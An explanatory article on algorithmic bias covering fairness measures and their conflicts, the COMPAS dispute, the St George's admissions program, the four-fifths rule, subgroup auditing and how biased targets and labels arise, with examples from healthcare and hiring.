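# Algorithmic bias in predictive systems, and the hard case of recommendations that follow users' racial preferences

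## What a predictive system does and what counts as bias in it

Algorithmic bias usually means that a computer system leaves one group of people systematically worse off than another. The debate centres on groups defined by race, sex, age or disability. Lawyers call such characteristics protected attributes, and the law or common morality limits unequal treatment based on them. Banks, employers, courts, hospitals and dating apps run systems that predict something about a person from other people's records and then act on the prediction. A complaint of bias may be about the accuracy of the predictions, the pattern of the results or whether that pattern is just, and people who argue about a system often have different complaints in mind.

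### From past records to a decision

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes predictive systems as starting from data about past cases, such as employees who did well, borrowers who repaid, or prisoners who reoffended after release. A bank that wants to automate its lending, for example, could use its records of several thousand old loans as training data. Each record lists features, which are facts the bank knew when the customer applied, such as income, occupation and existing debts. It also shows whether the customer repaid, which is the target variable the system has to predict. The bank presumably cares more about profit than about repayment itself, so the target is a stand-in for what the bank wants. During training, the system searches for the weights on the features that best reproduce the recorded outcomes. It then applies those weights to a new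 customer's features to produce a score.

A score can be binary (yes or no) or continuous, such as a number between 0 and 1. A continuous score about a future event is accurate or inaccurate for a group, not for any one person. If a hundred loan applicants are each given a 0.7 chance of repaying and seventy of them repay, the score was accurate, even though thirty defaulted.

The bank still needs a rule for turning scores into loan decisions. With a threshold of 0.8, it refuses the applicant who scored 0.7, and with a threshold of 0.6, it accepts. Somebody at the bank has to choose the threshold, because the data do not determine it. The choice depends on how much a default costs compared with what a good loan earns. Moving the threshold changes who gets a loan without changing the predictions.

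Search engines, job boards and dating apps mostly rank people or items instead of accepting or rejecting them, so the outcome depends on position in the list rather than on whether a score passes a threshold. *MODE* (Tomita, 2026), a paper on recommenders for job and dating platforms, uses a common model in which the probability that a user looks at the entry in position k falls as k rises, for instance as 1/k. If a user would like a certain profile 30% of the time after looking at it, that profile gets a like with probability 0.30 in first place and 0.06 in fifth. Under the same rule, the second entry gets half the attention of the first, however close their scores were. A person's exposure is how often a system shows their profile or item to others.

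### Recommending by other people's choices

Many recommenders rely on collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the choices of users who behaved similarly. If two viewers gave high marks to the same twenty films, and one of them also liked a twenty-first, the system suggests that film to the other. It needs no information about the films' genre or director, or about the viewers beyond their past choices. The same procedure works on a dating app, with likes in place of film ratings. Breeze, a Dutch app, gives its matching algorithm the text of users' profiles and their record of likes, but not their photographs, according to *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2024). Such a system does not record race, but likes that follow racial lines can still indicate it. A feature that does this is called a proxy.

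A film service has to satisfy only the viewer, but a dating app recommends other users, and a match requires interest from both people. Researchers call this kind of two-sided recommender "reciprocal." According to *Beyond Personalization* (2019), a survey of research on recommenders with several stakeholders, the RECON system was the first to use reciprocity in online dating. It calculated a compatibility score for each pair and recommended people to each other when the score was high.

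The formula used to combine two people's predicted interest in each other can change who is recommended. Suppose Ann would like Ben with probability 0.9 and Ben would like Ann with probability 0.1, while Ann and Carl would each like the other with probability 0.4. The arithmetic mean ranks Ben above Carl for Ann, by 0.5 to 0.4. The harmonic mean, which drops sharply when either number is low, ranks Carl above Ben, by 0.4 to 0.18. Carl is also the more likely match, because if the two decisions are independent, the chance that both people say yes is 0.16 for Ann and Carl and 0.09 for Ann and Ben. Tomita lists both means among the formulas in use and notes that such formulas lack a theoretical foundation. Breeze ranks by a "match percentage", the likelihood that both people will like each other, though the company says it does not know exactly how its algorithm calculates it.

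Two-sided systems also have a crowding problem. A few users are extremely popular, but each can have only a limited number of matches, so a platform that recommends them to everybody wastes most of its recommendations. One user's chances therefore depend on the lists that other users see. A person can do badly on a dating app because of the profiles it shows him or because it seldom shows his profile to others, but he can observe only the profiles he is shown.

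### St George's Hospital Medical School

An admissions program at a London medical school is one of the earliest documented cases of a system copying past human decisions. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and an admissions assessor, set out in the 1970s to automate the first reading of applications. Assessors rejected about three-quarters of applicants at this stage, based on the written form alone, and roughly 70% of those they interviewed got an offer. Franglen hoped to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors.

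*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, describes how the program came about. Franglen analysed how the staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results showed a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial screening. The panel's grading was the target variable. The school had tested whether the program agreed with the panel, but not whether the panel picked the applicants who would make the best doctors.

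The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth and sorted applicants into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian". It could deduct 15 points for a non-European name and deducted an average of 3 for being a woman, according to IEEE Spectrum. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator at the school, raised concerns, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential, as Joe Collier, then a senior lecturer there, recounts in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020).

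Collier's own discovery came in November 1986, when he walked past an open office door and saw Evans entering applications. He asked Evans to mark the applicant on the screen as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. He then asked for the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian, and the score was 37. Higher scores were worse, so the first version of the applicant would get an interview and the second would be rejected. The 18-point gap equals the two penalties added together. Collier had in effect varied only sex and race, which is about as clean a test of a scoring system as anyone can perform. He could do this only because someone gave him access to the machine.

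Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson reported that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. In February 1988, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures (Hansard, *st georges medical school*, 1988). The school later offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

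Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program added no new bias and only reflected what was already in the system. Its close agreement with the panel partly supports them. But the correlation was calculated across all applicants, so the program could have matched the panel closely overall while treating a small group somewhat more harshly than the panel had. The program also applied its penalties to every form, whereas human readers might have varied. The editorial reported that 12% of St George's students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. St George's was discriminating despite its higher percentage, and it is hard to conclude much from either figure without knowing who had applied to each school.

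### Error, disparity and unfairness

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in an older, neutral sense, to mean any deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, moral or legal, and a system can meet one while deviating from another. In their example, women make up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists in the United States, both far from women's share of the population. Whether either figure reflects a moral wrong depends on a moral standard and on how people enter these professions, which the percentages do not show.

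"Bias" can mean three things that anyone judging a system needs to separate. Statistical error is a gap between the predictions and the truth. A disparity is a measured difference in outcomes between groups, whether or not it is fair. An unfair disparity is one that a moral or legal standard condemns. A credit model that overstates every applicant's risk by the same amount has statistical error, but the error is equal across groups. A heart disease model that flags more 70-year-olds than 30-year-olds produces a disparity that few would object to. St George's program made little error by the test its designer had set, but its disparity was plainly unfair.

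The standards can also conflict. If the law forbids a bank to use a feature that helps predict repayment, Danks and London's analysis implies that the bank must deviate from either the legal standard or the statistical one. They also describe a developer who trains a system for allocating healthcare on data that show a fairer distribution than the real one, so that the system will not perpetuate the status quo. The developer makes the system statistically biased on purpose, for a moral reason. Danks and London conclude that an accusation of bias is uninformative until the accuser names the standard.

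The term is still used in different ways. Birhane (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias*, applies it to results that are unjust, inaccurate or merely different between groups. *Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* (2025) objects that the dominant accounts of bias assume an egalitarian view of justice. It argues that reasonable people dispute this view, so anyone who calls an algorithm biased in a policy setting is pressing a contested moral demand on others. The objection has less force against someone who reports the disparity as a number and argues separately that it is unfair, because reporting the number does not require a theory of justice.

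### Where bias comes from, and two legal terms

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum did much to found the subject with *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They were concerned with morally significant bias, in which a system discriminates unfairly by denying someone a good, or assigning a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. They divided it into three kinds by origin. Pre-existing bias, as at St George's, is present in society or in the designers before anyone builds the system. Technical bias comes from the design itself, as when a small screen hides some of the options or a programmer has to reduce a vague concept to a formula. Emergent bias appears in use, often because the users differ from those the designers expected, as when a system gives written instructions to people who cannot read.

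Other cases are harder to classify. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, discusses Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected bumps during car rides and reported them to help a city direct road repairs. Smartphones were more common in wealthy districts, so the app's reports favoured those districts. All of the types seem to fit, because the inequality between districts existed before the app, the design depended on a particular device, and the users did not match the designers' expectations. Stinson prefers to ask separately where in the system the bias is and who, if anyone, is to blame for it.

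Stinson's example from Toronto shows why blame should be considered separately. In 2020, school boards there assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then fell behind in hiring teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. Stinson calculates from US census data that 6.8% of people who identify as Asian or Pacific Islander have a surname starting with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. Alphabetical order became a proxy for race, apparently without anyone intending it.

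The law similarly distinguishes direct discrimination, which is treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, from indirect discrimination, which is applying a rule that looks neutral but burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification. The corresponding US terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. St George's program, which assigned applicants a racial category and penalised them for it, fits the description of direct discrimination, while the Toronto timetable looks more like indirect discrimination.

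Recommenders raise a further difficulty, because users may want a skewed result. A film service that offers a viewer mostly French films, because she mostly watches French films, seems harmless. A hiring tool that learns an employer's aversion to black applicants and ranks them low seems harmful, and the employer's satisfaction with the list does not justify it. A dating app that mostly suggests people of the user's own race resembles the film service, since it follows personal taste in a part of life where most people think taste should decide. It also resembles the hiring tool, since the people it does not suggest lose something. A preference-aligned bias is a disparity that matches the stated or observed preferences of a system's users. Showing that the system predicted those preferences correctly does not settle whether it is unfair.

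## Measuring whether a group is worse off

Measuring a disparity involves deciding which groups to compare, which outcome to count, and which measure to apply. Two competent people can make these decisions differently and reach opposite conclusions from the same records, as happened in the field's best-known dispute, over an American tool called COMPAS.

### Which groups, and which outcome

COMPAS estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Most of the argument about it concerns race, but the same score also corresponds to different reoffending rates for men and women. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the 2016 analysis that began the dispute, found that 47.5% of women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) used the same Florida records and found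 that women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. An auditor who compared only races would have missed this difference. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women to avoid the problem. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper on error rates, reports that base rates in criminal justice differ far more between men and women than between racial groups. A base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true.

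The outcome measured should matter to the people scored. A small difference in average scores may hurt nobody, but a refused loan or a longer sentence does. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) calculates the harm from a simple sentencing rule that gives the maximum sentence to everyone rated high risk and the minimum to everyone else. Suppose the tool wrongly gives a high rating to 40% of the people in one group who would not reoffend, and to 20% in another. If the maximum is ten months longer than the minimum, people in the first group who would not reoffend serve two months longer on average than their counterparts in the second.

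A high risk rating can also be a benefit. US federal courts use a different risk tool to decide which offenders get help to avoid reoffending, so an offender wrongly rated as safe can miss out on that help. An auditor therefore has to know what a rating leads to before deciding which mistakes count as harm.

### The measures and the case for each

A yes-or-no system either flags a person or does not, and the person either is a true case (the predicted outcome is true for them) or is not. Each member of a group is therefore counted as a true positive (TP), false positive (FP), true negative (TN) or false negative (FN). Most fairness measures require some ratio of these counts to be equal across groups.

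| Condition | What must be equal across groups | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of the group that the system flags | (TP + FP) / everyone |
| Equal false positive rates | Share flagged among people who are not true cases | FP / (FP + TN) |
| Equal false negative rates | Share missed among true cases | FN / (FN + TP) |
| Equal predictive value | Share of true cases among those flagged | TP / (TP + FP) |
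| Calibration | Share of true cases among people with the same score, at every score | P(true case, given score s) |

An auditor can check demographic parity without knowing who the true cases were, which helps when records of the outcome are missing or suspect. Chouldechova thinks it suits hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime. Demographic parity is also easy to satisfy badly, since an employer could choose the best applicants from one group and pick at random from the other.

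The case for equal error rates is based on what people actually do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if harmless people in one group get higher risk scores than harmless people in another, those with the higher scores have done nothing to warrant them.

Calibration matters most to whoever uses the score. If a score of seven means a 60% risk for men and a 45% risk for women, a judge has a reason to interpret it differently depending on the defendant's sex. Educational and psychological testers have long treated calibration as a basic requirement.

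Equal predictive value is similar to calibration but applies at a single threshold, and a calibrated score does not guarantee it. Suppose a system flags everyone who scores above 0.5, and the people it flags all score 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other. If the scores are calibrated, a flag is right 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second.

### Why the measures conflict

Take two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, the system finds 80% of the true cases, and 80% of the people it flags are true cases.

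| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Other people flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of group flagged | 50% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 200 = 20% |
| Predictive value | 400 / 500 = 80% | 160 / 200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |

The system finds the same share of true cases in both groups, and its flags are correct equally often. But a person who is not a true case is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

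The gap follows from arithmetic. Write p for the base rate, FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the predictive value. In a group of N people, there are N × p × (1 − FNR) true positives and N × (1 − p) × FPR false positives. By the definition of predictive value, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Putting these together gives Chouldechova's identity:

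FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A, this is 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20. For group B, it is 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05. The second and third terms are the same for both groups, so the whole difference comes from the first term, the odds of being a true case.

It follows that if two groups have different base rates and a system's flags are equally reliable in both, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups (Chouldechova's impossibility result). The only exceptions are trivial systems that never raise a false alarm or never find a true case. A designer can still choose which equality to give up. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping the predictive value at 80% would mean finding only 20% of A's true cases. Alternatively, raising B's false positive rate to 20% would give B 160 false alarms alongside its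 160 correct flags, so only half of its flags would be right. Chouldechova prefers, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ, for instance by using a different threshold for each group.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the predicted outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who don't. All three can hold only if the available information allows perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. With equal base rates, even a useless system that gives everyone the base rate as a score meets the conditions. A system can nearly meet them only if it is close to one of these two situations, so allowing small deviations does not remove the conflict. The theorem applies to any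 way of producing scores, including a panel of human judges.

### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica, a news organisation, used a public records request to get COMPAS scores for people in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters matched the scores to criminal records and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. Scores ran from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated anything above 4 as higher risk. The main comparison covered 7,214 defendants awaiting trial.

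Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its ratings were equally predictive for both races. ProPublica's own counts largely support this, since 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with the higher rating reoffended. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel independently reanalysed the data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race. ProPublica agreed that the predictive values were similar, but answered that the errors still differed by race, because they tended to overstate the risk of black defendants and understate that of white defendants.

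Both sets of figures were right. ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they reoffended and checked how COMPAS had rated them, while Northpointe grouped them by rating and checked whether they reoffended. The two calculations use the same four counts with different denominators. Chouldechova showed that the results had to differ because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended. If white defendants kept their own base rate but had the black defendants' predictive value and false negative rate, her formula would put their false positive rate at 27%. On that calculation, the base rates account for about 17 points of the 21-point gap between the groups' false positive rates.

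Criminal history did not explain the whole gap either. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a higher-risk rating. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, they still had 1.7 times the odds.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied its date cutoff incorrectly, which raised the two-year reoffending rate in its data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake lowers the predictive values but barely changes the error rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

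### What a gap in error rates can mean

Corbett-Davies and Goel think error rates are the wrong thing to look at. Suppose a judge detains everyone whose risk is above 25%, whatever their race. A group with more high-risk people will usually also have more people above the line who would not have reoffended, so its false positive rate will be higher even though the threshold is the same. A higher rate may therefore mean that a group faces a harsher threshold, or only that its base rate is higher. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Discrimination depends on where the line is drawn for each group, but error rates also depend on the risks of people far from the line.

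A group's false positive rate can fall while the group becomes worse off. In a variation on one of their examples, suppose the police start arresting members of group A for minor drug offences, and this brings in 300 more people whom the system correctly rates as harmless. False positives stay at 100, but the number of harmless people assessed rises from 500 to 800. The false positive rate falls from 20% to 12.5%, although 300 more people have been arrested.

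Forcing the rates to be equal can also do harm. In the Broward data, the police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If the best policy were to detain everyone with a risk of at least 25%, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would be to lower the threshold to 17% for white defendants and raise it to 31% for black defendants. Some white defendants would go to jail while riskier black defendants went free. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that much of the resulting harm would fall on black communities, since most victims of violence know their attacker. They also show that a designer could equalise the rates by discarding information about black defendants until their scores were barely better than chance.

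They favour using the most accurate risk estimates available and one threshold for everyone, but they do not think calibration is enough to show that a system is fair. A bank that wanted to avoid black customers could score applicants by postcode alone. If black and white applicants within each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away reliable borrowers because they live in poor areas. An auditor who finds that a score is calibrated should therefore also check whether the system ignored information that would have distinguished good risks from bad.

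The main reply to their objection is that recorded base rates may be wrong. Courts observe only arrests and convictions, not reoffending itself. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If offenders in one group are more likely to be caught, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing, and that part cannot justify the difference in error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that distorted outcome records are perhaps the most serious obstacle in the field, but answer that arrests for violent crime roughly match what victims report about offenders' race, while drug arrests do not. Their objection is therefore fairly strong for predictions of violence, but weaker for the general COMPAS score at the centre of the dispute, where a new drug arrest counted as reoffending.

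### The four-fifths rule

Many auditors use a simpler test from American employment guidelines. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 60% of white applicants and 45% of black applicants, the ratio is 0.75 and the employer fails the test. The rule is in effect a looser form of demographic parity, because it allows some difference between groups' selection rates.

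Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that computer scientists took the four-fifths rule, which is only one part of the law, renamed it the "disparate impact" metric and built it into popular fairness software. The law on disparate impact prohibits only unjustified disparities, and a ratio of selection rates can't show whether a disparity is justified. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion, because the diploma had little to do with performing the job. If the diploma had been necessary for the work, the same disparity would have been legal.

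The ratio is not a reliable warning sign either. Suppose a firm hires 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women. The ratio is 0.84, which passes the 0.8 threshold, but chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. A firm that hires five of ten men and three of ten women fails with a ratio of 0.6, although chance could easily explain the difference. Under the regulation, smaller differences may still count if they are statistically and practically significant, which addresses the first problem. Software that checks only whether the ratio is above 0.8 would miss such differences.

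The rule's official standing has also weakened. In December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination, approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that employers remain liable for disparate impact under the statute. The National Law Review reported that the commission had earlier said its action would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. A ratio of 0.8 was not the legal test before the change, and employers now have even less reason to rely on it.

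### Small groups and hidden intersections

A group's average can hide a subgroup that is much worse off. Suppose 100 black men, 100 black women, 100 white men and 100 white women apply for jobs, and an employer hires 70 black men, 30 black women, 30 white men and 70 white women. Half of the applicants of each race and half of each sex get a job, so separate checks by race and by sex show no disparity, even though black women do much worse than black men or white women. Real systems can fail this way too. Buolamwini and Gebru found in 2018 that commercial face-analysis programs had trouble identifying the sex of dark-skinned people, especially dark-skinned women.

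An auditor can check every combination of attributes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Six attributes with two values each give 64 combinations, and many will contain only a handful of people. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how extreme the results for a group of a given size must be before an auditor can rule out chance. In a simple version of this calculation, a system that rejects half of all applicants will reject all four members of a fairly treated group about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff. If the system rejects 80% of applicants, even thirteen rejections out of thirteen would not be enough to rule out chance. A finding of "no significant disparity" in such a small group is therefore very weak evidence that the system treats the group fairly.

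Some common statistical tools also fail when a group is very small. The bootstrap, for example, estimates uncertainty by drawing repeated samples from the data and measuring how much the result varies. If all four people in a group were rejected, every new sample will also contain four rejections, so the estimated uncertainty will be zero. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns against using the bootstrap for very small samples and proposes tests that change with the size of the group.

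Another approach is to search for the worst-affected subgroup. *humancompatible.detect* (2025), a software toolkit, has a method that compares two sets of people, such as accepted and rejected applicants, and finds the subgroup whose share differs most between them. If black women were 5% of those accepted and 15% of those rejected, the discrepancy would be 10 points. The data needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, which makes the method practical. But it tends to pick out large subgroups. If a system rejects half of all applicants, including every member of a subgroup that makes up 1% of them, the discrepancy for that subgroup is only 2 points.

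Checking hundreds of subgroups creates the opposite risk of false alarms. At the usual 5% cutoff, an auditor who tests 738 subgroups in a perfectly fair system should expect to flag about 37 of them. A flagged gap may also be only the sum of separate penalties, as *LLM GerryMandering* (Shukla, 2026) points out. If a language model marks women down by 5 points and members of a lower caste by 10, a 15-point penalty for lower-caste women is just the two added together. Only a larger penalty would show that the model treats the combination itself differently. Shukla tested 13 open language models on 10,000 invented Indian personas with six identity attributes. The standard criterion flagged 7.1% of the 738 subgroups on average, and a method that first subtracts the separate penalties flagged 3.0%. The distinction helps auditors find the cause and choose a remedy, but the lower-caste women in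 the example are still 15 points worse off when the penalties only add up.

A repaired system needs to be audited as carefully as the original. *CIFA* (2026), a protocol for auditing face-analysis software, ranks subgroups by how badly the system serves them, applies a remedy, and repeats the audit with the same subgroups. Overall accuracy can rise without any improvement for the worst-served subgroup, and an auditor who redefines the subgroups between audits may not notice.

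All of these checks assume that the records fairly represent the people the system will judge. A bank, for example, knows whether its past borrowers repaid but not whether the applicants it refused would have. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), by researchers at Google, New York University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows that this kind of selection can make comparisons between subgroups invalid unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about how the selection worked. Even with representative data, equal performance across subgroups is an unreliable sign of fairness if the data reflect real inequalities. The paper recommends that auditors report their assumptions about what shaped the data alongside their measurements.

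## Tracing the disadvantage to the target, the data or the features

An auditor who finds a disparity then needs to find its cause, because a remedy for one cause often does nothing about another. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, illustrate this with two colleagues at a hospital. A researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men because its training data has too few examples of women. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, retrains the model, and it improves. Her co-worker trains a system to choose lab technicians from their résumés, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. It rates few women as suitable, so he collects many more women's résumés. This changes nothing, because the original ratings were unfair to women and the added ones come from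 the same source.

Barocas and Selbst (2014) write in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that data may carry the prejudices of earlier decision makers or reflect biases widespread in society, and that some of the useful regularities a system finds are really old patterns of exclusion. Suresh and Guttag list seven sources of harm, from the history behind the data to the way people use the finished system.

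An auditor can check the main causes in a fixed order, starting with the target variable, then the labels (the recorded values of the target), then who is in the data, and finally the features. Each check relies on the ones before it. Accurate labels still measure the wrong thing if the target is wrong, and adding people to a dataset with wrong labels adds more wrong labels. Developers usually decide which features to keep based on how much they improve accuracy, and they calculate accuracy from the labels.

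### A target that measures the wrong thing

The best-documented case of a bad target is a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the tool using its inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, data that outside researchers rarely get.

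The tool calculated a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, including the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, and compared the health of those with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At any given score, black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia.

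The disadvantage came from the target, because the hospital wanted to find the patients who most needed care but the tool predicted how much each patient would cost. It predicted cost well for both black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other explanations, such as difficulty with transport or childcare, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' treatment of black patients. Because of this gap, even accurate predictions of cost would understate how sick black patients were relative to white patients.

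This tool would have passed a calibration test against cost, but such a test uses the tool's own target as the standard, so an auditor can't use it to discover that the target is wrong.

The study estimates how much the target mattered in two ways, the first of which is a simulation. The researchers replaced the healthiest white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows the size of the problem, but no hospital could select patients this way, because the simulation used illnesses that a real tool would have to predict.

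For the second estimate, they trained three new models on the same data, each with a different target, and looked at the 3% of patients each model rated as highest risk.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
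| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of black patients. The model became somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones. Doctors' judgement had done much less to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

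The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to change only the target, to one that combined health and cost, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, since a patient usually has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits, so the count may understate the gap. There were reasons to choose cost as the target. The programme was partly meant to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

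To find a bad target, an auditor can ask what the system's owner wants, find a measure closer to that goal, and compare how groups with the same score do on it. For instance, a college that predicts applicants' grades could check whether students from different groups with the same predicted grade graduate at different rates. If they do, the college can retrain the model on a better target without any special fairness technique.

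### Labels that record somebody's judgement

Even with a sensible target, the labels can be wrong for one group. The risk is obvious when a label is somebody's past decision, such as the panel gradings that the St George's program copied. Barocas (2019) points out in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that developers treat these records as the truth, so a model trained on prejudiced decisions scores well on standard evaluations. Correcting the labels is difficult because nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have performed if treated fairly.

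Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is a well-known example of a system trained on a company's past records. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is based on accounts from five people who knew the project. In 2014, a team in Edinburgh began building software to rate applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men.

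By 2015 Amazon realised that the ratings for technical jobs favoured men. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Engineers made the models neutral to the terms they had found, but could not be sure that the models would not use others. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

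Dastin does not report what outcome the models predicted, so it is unclear which fault was to blame. If they predicted whom Amazon would hire, and managers had preferred men to equally able women, the labels were biased and new ones would fix the problem. If the models instead rated applicants by how closely they resembled earlier ones, the shortage of women in the data could have put women at a disadvantage without any prejudiced decisions, and new labels would not fix that.

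Labels can also be wrong because an institution watches one group more closely. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents in each of two districts commit an offence. The police arrest 40 of them in the heavily patrolled district and 20 in the other. A model trained on arrests will put the risk at 4% in the first district and 2% in the second, although the true rate is 10% in both. More arrest data would only make these wrong estimates more precise. Suresh and Guttag argue that COMPAS had this problem, because police patrol minority communities more heavily and the tool used arrest records both as inputs and as its measure of reoffending. Corbett-Davies and Goel's comparison with victims' reports suggests that the distortion is worse for drug offences than for violent crime.

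The same thing can happen in a factory that measures poor work by recorded errors. The site with the most inspectors will record the most errors, and if managers respond by inspecting it more, the gap will grow. Medical records may show who has a diagnosis, while the hospital wants to know who has the disease. Doctors misdiagnose some groups more often than others, particularly when the diagnosis depends on assessing pain. Clicks are a similarly poor label for what a recommender's users prefer.

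An auditor can test labels against a measure that does not depend on the decisions of the people who produced them. An employer could ask a new panel to grade a sample of old applications with the names removed, and a police force could compare its arrests with victim surveys. If the gap between groups is much smaller on the independent measure, the labels are probably at fault. The remedy is to measure the outcome again more carefully. Suresh and Guttag describe a project in Chicago that analysed tweets by young people involved in gangs. The researchers hired people from the community to interpret the tweets, because some phrases that sounded aggressive to outsiders were lyrics by a local rapper.

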